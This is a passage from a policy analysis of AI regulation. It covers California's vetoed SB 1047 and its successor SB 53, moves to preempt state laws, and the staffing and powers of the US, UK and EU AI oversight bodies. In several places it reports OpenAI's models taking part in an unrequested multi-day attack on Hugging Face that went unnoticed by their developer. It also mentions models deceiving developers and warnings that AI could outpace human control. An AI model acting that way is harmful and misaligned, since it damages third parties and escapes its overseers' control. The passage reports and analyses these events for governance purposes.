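Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma constantly but rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, including his writing on how competition narrows the options that companies and countries consider, and how experts defend technologies they are committed to. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen similarly argues that governments that treat AI as a contest for national security learn less from each other's rules.

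Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but he didn't explain how to identify them or how they could influence powerful companies. His preference for small, reversible steps is also poorly suited to problems that need large changes quickly, such as climate change. AI may be another such problem. If research is accelerating as much as METR's figures for Anthropic suggest, a government that takes one small step a year could fall further behind every year.

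### Early rules entrench too

Laws can become as hard to change as technologies. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that businesses adapt to a new statute, a compliance industry grows up around it, and inertia then protects even a badly designed law. Because California's market is large, its rule on furniture flammability became in effect a national standard, and people learned only later that it had filled homes with potentially toxic chemicals. Dickinson and Frazier see the same danger in bills that single out models by the computing power used to train them, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did, because ordinary models will eventually exceed a threshold meant for the largest. They would rather have judges decide most AI cases under general law.

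Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, draw the opposite lesson from Collingridge and defend the EU AI Act as early but flexible. They point out that strict rules did not ruin aviation or medicine. The risk of a fatal accident was about 1 in 25,000 per North American flight in 1959 and is now about 1 in 29 million for American and European flights. But the American law requiring rigorous drug trials followed the thalidomide disaster, in which more than 10,000 babies were born with severe abnormalities. Their examples show that regulation and innovation can coexist, but not that rules must come early to work.

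How much it matters that laws are hard to change depends on the cost of late control. In the earlier example, suppose legislators repeal an unnecessary rule with probability *r*. The early rule then costs 10 − 4*r* on average. If late control costs 40, waiting costs 8 on average, so acting early is better only if *r* is above one half. Congress took 38 years to update its food additive ban, so Dickinson and Frazier have reason to doubt that American legislators would repeal unnecessary rules that often. The EU amended its AI Act within two years, but it did so mainly to postpone duties and under pressure from a deadline.

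If late control is impossible, waiting leads to a loss of 20 in the example, while even a rule that is never repealed leads to only half that loss. Concern that laws will be hard to repeal is therefore a good reason to wait before regulating a product that an authority can later order off the market, but a much weaker one when a company is about to publish the weights of a model that could help people carry out serious attacks.

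## California's veto of SB 1047 and the laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, and a milder law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

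### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have taken on the same duties only if it spent more than $10 million on further training.

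Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to recall published weights. But they would also have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a catastrophe, which is harder to ensure once anyone can download the model.

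The bill would then have required the developer to test for "critical harm" before releasing the model or using it for anything except training and evaluation. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it in its own business. The bill therefore covered internal deployment, which most AI laws leave out.

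SB 1047 would have required an outside audit of each developer every year from 2026. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

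### Supporters and opponents

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28 and the Senate 30–9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1 in May, according to California Compute, so opposition grew over the summer even though Wiener softened the bill.

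The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, as did the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener argued that governments usually wait until a technology has done harm and then regret waiting. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and got some, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

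OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted Congress to handle the risks it addressed. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would stifle innovation and endanger the state's position as the global centre of the industry. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that it would discourage developers from sharing models with academics and small companies.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected to the design of the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that states should leave AI risks to Washington.

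One of Newsom's objections was that SB 1047 selected models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". There is some support for this, since open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed ones within months, spreading dangerous abilities beyond the biggest developers. But the abilities that worried governments most in 2026 appeared first in the largest companies' newest models, such as Claude Mythos Preview. A size threshold catches a danger when it first appears, which is when a warning is most useful. If small models are dangerous too, they need an additional rule, but the large ones should still be covered. Later legislators evidently agreed, since SB 53, which Newsom signed, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, as does the leading bill in Congress.

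Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of where the model was used or whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Regulating by use is sensible for hiring software, but it fails for a model that does damage before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's models did in the attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it experiments with its models.

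SB 1047 might not have prevented that attack either. Its ban on using dangerous models exempted "reasonable evaluation", and the damage was probably far below the bill's threshold for critical harm. But the bill's duty of reasonable care began before training. OpenAI would probably also have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning about it, because the bill counted a model's unrequested actions as an incident if they clearly raised the risk of critical harm.

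Newsom's broadest objection was that the technology was in its infancy and that rules should follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. Some of that evidence came less than six months after the veto, when METR published its first measurements of time horizons, which showed rapid growth. The measurements strengthened the case for acting soon, although they couldn't show which precautions would work. Newsom also wanted rules that keep pace with the technology, but SB 1047 provided for this by having a state agency revise the computing threshold every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new nine-member board. The weakness of this procedure was that the agency could not lower the $100 million cost threshold.

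Supporters replied that waiting for evidence about catastrophes meant waiting for one to happen. Senator Wiener said in a statement that the companies themselves called the risks real and rapidly increasing, and that nobody could enforce their voluntary commitments. This argument is persuasive for irreversible harms, but weaker as a defence of every clause in the bill. A legislator could accept the danger and still doubt that annual audits would reduce it, since hardly anyone had experience of auditing such models.

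### The second attempt

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. The report recommended basing policy on empirical research and making AI developers more transparent, and SB 53 built on those recommendations, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025).

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and the Assembly passed it on September 12, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models*. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, notes that SB 53 dropped the mandatory audits and "kill switch" of the earlier proposals in favour of transparency.

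| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one, starting before training | Publish and follow one, and update it yearly |
| Dangerous models | No use or release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developers assess catastrophic risks and disclose the results |
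| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, but only for violations that do harm or imminently threaten it | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

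The one-year gap between SB 1047 and SB 53 overstates the delay caused by the veto. SB 1047 would have become law in January 2025, but its audits and large penalties would not have started until January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Until then, the attorney general could have enforced developers' safety duties mainly by asking a court for an order.

The larger loss was in the law's content. Under SB 53, a company that finds its model dangerous must disclose the risk but may still release the model, unless that would violate its own safety plan. The law doesn't require an independent check of the plan. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties.

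SB 53 has some advantages over SB 1047. The state can fine a company for failing to publish its plan or report an incident, according to the law firm Steptoe, while SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied only when a violation harmed or threatened someone. False statements about risk also count as violations, according to McGuireWoods (2025), and a state department must recommend updates to the law every year. A legislator who believed nobody yet knew how to make these models safe could reasonably prefer a law that first forces companies to show what they are doing.

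New York followed with the RAISE Act. In June 2025, its legislature passed a stricter bill that banned deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring the text close to SB 53. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and assigned a state office to oversee developers. The duties start in January 2027.

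### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 has led to published safety documents and accusations of violations, but apparently no fines. Anthropic published its safety framework in December 2025, before the law required it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of possibly breaking the law with its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could make this accusation because OpenAI's commitment was public.

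It is too early to count incident reports because the state will not begin publishing its annual anonymous summaries until 2027, according to McGuireWoods. The reports may also leave out a lot, since SB 53 requires a company to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face may therefore not have qualified. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

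Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued the company on November 16, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The front page of the complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not cite SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

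The California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. If so, a shorter reporting deadline alone would have achieved little, because OpenAI could not have reported an attack it had not noticed. An audit of OpenAI's monitoring might have found the gap, but only if it had covered test environments.

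### Attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. This is called preemption, and technology companies want Congress to apply it to AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow companies down. Complying with dozens of different laws is a burden, but the argument for preemption is weaker for frontier models because New York copied much of California's law.

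Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to preempt them that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists SB 53 among the possible targets. The order's lawsuits can override a state law only if a court agrees. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information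 Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Lawsuits can still lead a state to change a law without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. The suits were probably not the only reason, because Colorado businesses had wanted changes since 2024.

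The most serious proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on frontier models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. California had given up on requiring audits after the veto, less than two years earlier. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft a true compromise that was unpopular on all sides, but thought that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

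Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. If that version passes, California could keep SB 53 and add to it. The full text of the revision was not public at the end of November. The bill will have to be reintroduced in January, when a new Congress with a Democratic majority in the House takes office.

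### Slowness and refusal

SB 1047 took 204 days from introduction to final passage, compared with 38 months from proposal to signature for the EU AI Act. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature. Legislative delay does not explain why California had no frontier AI law in force in 2025.

California's governor is what political scientists call a veto point, a person or body whose refusal can stop a law. Legislators can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 1047 ​passed the Senate with 30 votes, enough for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. An override attempt was unlikely anyway, because the legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

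Shorter procedures and more staff can make a slow government faster, but they would not have changed Newsom's mind. Supporters of a vetoed bill have to persuade whoever vetoed it, propose a weaker bill, or try another government. Wiener proposed a weaker bill, and New York's legislators weakened theirs before their governor had vetoed anything, so the mere possibility of a veto can change a law.

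Opposition from people with no formal vote on a bill may also stop it. A frontier AI bill by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate in 2026 after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator and won a seat in that chamber.

Whether blocking a measure is a failure depends on the measure's merits. The Senate also blocked one when 99 senators voted against the moratorium, which left California free to pass SB 53. Someone who thinks SB 1047 would have driven developers away without making anyone safer will see the veto as a safeguard that worked.

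In Congress, it is harder to tell whether a bill has stalled because the calendar is full or because leaders don't want a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026 and none had reached the House floor. House leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they rarely have to explain why one is still waiting. More time and staff would help with a full calendar, but not with leaders' reluctance to hold a vote.

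## State capacity and the AI safety institutes

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A government that has passed a law on AI, for example, needs people who can tell whether companies obey it. The main public bodies that examine AI models differ widely in this capacity. The American centre gets $10 million a year. The British institute gets about eight times as much but cannot give a company orders. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three but only a few dozen people to examine the most capable models.

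### What state capacity means

In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions throughout the country. A Chinese emperor could have a courtier executed at will but had little idea what a farmer in a distant province earned. A modern democracy has less despotic power, but it can collect income tax from most people's wages before they are paid.

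State capacity is close to what Mann called infrastructural power. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama added autonomy as a separate measure in *What Is Governance?* (2013). Capacity depends on things like a bureaucracy's revenue and the training of its officials, while autonomy is the bureaucracy's freedom from detailed political instructions. Fukuyama thought the best amount of autonomy lies somewhere between officials needing permission for everything, which prevents them from using their expertise, and answering to nobody, in which case they may ignore elected leaders. He thought this amount is higher for competent officials than for incompetent or corrupt ones.

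Capacity is easy to confuse with speed, political will and legal authority. The EU passed the Digital Omnibus quickly, in under eight months, but it expects to spend 2027 adding about 40 posts to enforce the AI Act. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a matter of political will. Legal authority is part of capacity but achieves little alone, because an office that may demand access to a model also needs staff who know how to test it.

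### What it takes to oversee a frontier model

A body that oversees frontier models needs at least five things:

- Expert staff who understand how companies train and deploy models. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that governments need such people to set computing thresholds or to specify what auditors must be able to check.
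- Computing power, because testers may have to run a model on the same tasks many times, and AI agents can work on a single task for hours.
- Access to models before release, preferably including versions without safeguards, since attackers may find a way around those.
- Information that only the company has, such as how it trained the model, what its own tests found and what has gone wrong.
- Independence from the companies, and from politicians who might prefer a different result.

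Having some of these does not make up for lacking the others. For example, an institute with fifty excellent testers but no access to unreleased models can test only what the public is already using.

### The American centre

CAISI gets $10 million a year, ABC News reported in November 2026. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. Proposals in Washington would raise the budget to $20 million, enough for 80 people on the same assumption, or to $100 million, slightly more than the centre's British counterpart gets now.

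The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired them within days. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director resigned in July after three months. Since then Arvind Raman has done the job while also running the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Officials can still use unpublished results, but outside researchers can't check them, customers can't use them to compare products, and a company whose model did badly avoids public embarrassment.

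Meanwhile the White House has taken more control. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

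In Fukuyama's terms, the centre is losing autonomy and may gain capacity. People who favour the change expect it to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The president's staff are also more likely to act on findings from people who work beside them. Critics fear that the White House could soften or withhold findings that the industry dislikes. Outsiders would struggle to notice this as long as the centre publishes nothing.

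### The British institute

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in 2023 with £100 million. Its budget is now about $80 million (£60 million) a year, judging by ABC News's comparison of it with the American centre. In August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer.

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spends the money over three years, its annual budget will rise by about two thirds. The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

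The institute's founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, who chairs it, compared it to a start-up inside government. It can pay more than the civil service usually does, and it has hired senior people from the companies it tests, including Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as becoming a blueprint for other governments.

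### Counting the AI Office's staff

Published counts of the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140 because they cover different people. In early 2024 the European Commission planned for about 100 staff, including 20 transferred from its own departments, and expected no extra money from the EU's 2021–2027 budget, according to Euronews (2024). About a year later, European Business Review reported around 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. The total had passed 125 by September 2025 and 140 by mid-2026.

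The totals include many people who don't enforce anything, because the Office also promotes European AI. The European Commission lists six units, including "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The two most important for frontier models are Regulation and Compliance, which deals with the law, and AI Safety, which deals with how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Together they had 71 people, about half of the Office, when enforcement began in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

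The lowest recent counts appear to cover only the AI Safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A few days before enforcement began, Stan (2026) put the number at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Some people may have left in the meantime, or Virkkunen may have included staff whom Stan did not.

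Reports of new posts also differ. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more people would begin monitoring AI companies, while Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, and if so, most of the new staff had not started when the Office gained its powers.

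The Office has grown more slowly than planned. In June 2025 the Commission was aiming for 202 full-time-equivalent staff by the end of that year, according to *Answer for question E-001868/25* (Virkkunen, 2025). Unless that target covered people outside the Office, the Office was still about 60 short in mid-2026. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported plans to hire 53 more people because the Office was about to take on more of the Act's enforcement.

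Even with the new posts, the two units would have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

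| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year (November 2026) | £100 million at the start (2023); about £60 million a year (November 2026); £120 million more announced (October 2026) | €46.5 million at the start |
| All staff | "Tiny", with no exact count (November 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 140 (mid-2026) |
| Staff closest to frontier models | Not separately counted | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) | 36 to just over 40 in AI Safety (mid-2026); 71 with Regulation and Compliance (August 2026) |
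| Power to compel a company | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Sources | ABC News | ABC News, Transformer, Hürriyet Daily News | Transformer, Pisonero Hernández, Politis, Stan |

The staff numbers are not strictly comparable. The British count of technical staff includes people who do basic research or build software, and the Regulation and Compliance unit in Brussels is probably mostly lawyers and policy specialists. A regulator needs lawyers, but it also needs technical staff to test whether a model can design a pathogen.

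### Why hiring is hard

AI companies pay far more than governments. In 2025 the EU's AI Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, on which staff pay little tax. Transformer reported that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million, and that a few have received packages worth hundreds of millions. One such package could exceed the AI Office's starting budget. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who negotiated the Digital Omnibus, said that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

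No government comes close to matching the pay at AI companies. Most American federal employees cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year, and the British institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered senior researchers up to £145,000, roughly the same amount. The institute still hired about 90 technical people. Some experts evidently accept much lower pay for interesting work, early access to new models or the chance to influence policy. Governments can therefore recruit without matching the companies' pay, provided they don't lose willing applicants for other reasons.

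Recruitment in the EU takes several months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait, said Risto Uuk, who follows the AI Act for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser at the EU's AI Office closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty nine months later. By August 2026 the Office had a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate.

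Nationality rules further limit whom the Commission can hire. Its staff must be EU citizens, and it is under informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that very few AI experts hold European citizenship, and that many who do move to the United States for the pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

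Work on weapons and cyberattacks can also require a security clearance. The United States normally clears only its own citizens for secret work, and Britain usually expects applicants to have lived there for several years. These rules are easier to justify than balancing nationalities, because foreign intelligence services would want to know which models can help build a biological weapon. But many AI researchers work outside the country where they were born, so the rules exclude a large share of qualified people.

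### Budgets and company spending

A model above SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold costs at least ten times as much to train as the American centre spends in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent over $90 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres and servers. At that rate, it spent the equivalent of the centre's annual budget about every hour and the British institute's roughly every eight hours.

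Testing an AI model costs much less than developing one, so comparing the safety institutes' budgets with those of AI companies makes the institutes look weaker than they are. An institute does not have to train its own frontier model, but it does have to hire from the same small group of specialists, rent the same scarce chips and repeat much of its work each time a company releases a new model. When companies bid up salaries and chip prices, a fixed public budget buys less oversight.

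### What the British institute's money buys

Britain's AI Security Institute says that in June 2026 it publicly released parts of its evaluation software and a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. Smaller governments can use these tools without hiring a team large enough to develop them. The institute has also agreed to work with Germany and Australia.

The institute also informs ministers, and their use of its findings is easier to trace. On April 15, 2026, after the institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview, two ministers wrote to British business leaders about the growing cyber threat. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained that the most serious attacks used to depend on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that new models could increasingly find weaknesses without that expertise. Mythos Preview was not yet on general release,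 so companies had some time to act on the warning.

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a more alarming assessment. They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They were highly uncertain, but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more powerful systems.

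The institute's own measurements support part of this. It had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then have improved even faster. These figures show rapid progress in one area, but the warning about control depends more on judgement, which is presumably why the directors stressed their uncertainty.

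Burnham published the letter the next day and told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would seek agreement on a Manchester Compact when it leads the G20 in 2027. The compact would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, making developers disclose risks and report incidents, letting independent experts check developers' work, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

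One day is very fast, but the letter was only one of the causes. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. The week before, a cyberattack, probably assisted by AI, forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Budget money came a month before the letter. If the institute knew in February that the doubling time had fallen, its evidence was nine months old when it appeared in the letter, although the institute may well have told officials earlier.

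The institute probably helped most by making the warning credible. Amodei and the heads of other AI companies have issued similar warnings, but they also sell the technology, so a politician has reason to question their motives. Burnham could instead cite measurements by his own government's staff.

Capacity therefore probably helped the government notice the danger sooner. But if recognition ends only when somebody in power proposes a rule, it had not ended for British AI developers by December 2026. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The cyber security bill he promised to pass makes essential services, data centres and IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours, so it covers the victims of dangerous models rather than the companies that make them.

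### Expertise without legal powers

No British law gives the institute the right to test a model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If the report is correct, one of the most competent public testing bodies in the world could not examine that model before release, and more staff or a larger budget would not have helped.

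After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to the government to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough or whether it was considering new legal requirements. The letter is on the UK Parliament's website. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

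Giving an AI safety institute legal powers could damage the relationships it relies on for information. A company may hide an unfinished model or an embarrassing test result from a regulator that can fine it, even if it would show them to researchers who cannot.

Britain gets around this problem in aviation by separating investigation from punishment. Air accident investigators have a legal right to examine wreckage and obtain records to find causes, while other bodies decide on penalties. Parliament could likewise give the institute a right of access and leave penalties to a separate regulator. Companies would still worry that findings might reach the regulator, but they could no longer refuse a test because they expected to do badly. The EU has given both jobs to the AI Office, and its first year with these powers should show whether companies become less open.

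### How many people are enough

Only a few companies make frontier models, so a regulator might not need thousands of inspectors. Suppose ten developers each release five models a year, about as many as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If three specialists need three weeks to test a model for one kind of danger, testing all 50 would take 450 person-weeks, which is a year's work for about ten people working 44 weeks each.

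Testing for four of the systemic risks listed in the AI Act (biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control) would take about 41 people, roughly the AI Safety unit's entire staff. That would leave the unit no time to investigate incidents, read safety plans or develop new tests when models become too capable for the old ones. If tests take twice as long because AI agents work on longer tasks, the unit would need about 82 people for them.

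A small team can therefore do useful work by testing only the models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors and spending more time on companies with a bad record. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. On November 16 it briefed its advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk, so its staff are following the field even if they cannot test every model.

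Fines and lawsuits need more people than testing does. According to Lawfare, the Commission had a larger staff with years of experience in competition cases when it began enforcing its law on online platforms, yet it imposed no fines in the first year. The largest possible fine for Alphabet under the AI Act would exceed €9 billion, almost 200 times the AI Office's starting budget, so the company could afford to spend heavily to fight it. The Digital Omnibus also made the Office responsible for AI systems that companies build on their own models and for those inside the largest online platforms. Forty technical experts may be enough to identify a dangerous model but too few to win several cases against companies like Alphabet at once.

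### Dependence on the industry

Public bodies also rely on the companies for much of their expertise. Hiring from OpenAI and DeepMind gives the British institute people who know how a frontier developer works and where it is likely to be weak. But staff who hope to return to a company may hesitate to offend it, especially if it pays five or ten times as much.

Politicians and advisers have also taken jobs outside government. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. Officials found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. He has since told an interviewer that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", The Star reported. The parliamentary committee that questioned voluntary commitments was also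 concerned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role.

None of this shows that the companies have influenced a test result. The institute's warnings to ministers were unflattering to the industry, and Anthropic's decision to withhold a model, if the report is right, suggests that the company and the institute are not especially close. Long bans on moving to industry would reduce the risk but would also put off applicants who already face a large pay cut. Publishing methods and results has fewer drawbacks and lets outsiders judge the work for themselves. By that standard, the British institute is in a better position than the American centre.

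Independence can also go too far, as Fukuyama pointed out. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it requested in July. Members of Parliament cannot easily judge whether the institute deserves its extra £120 million if they struggle to meet the people who run it.

### Governments' own use of AI

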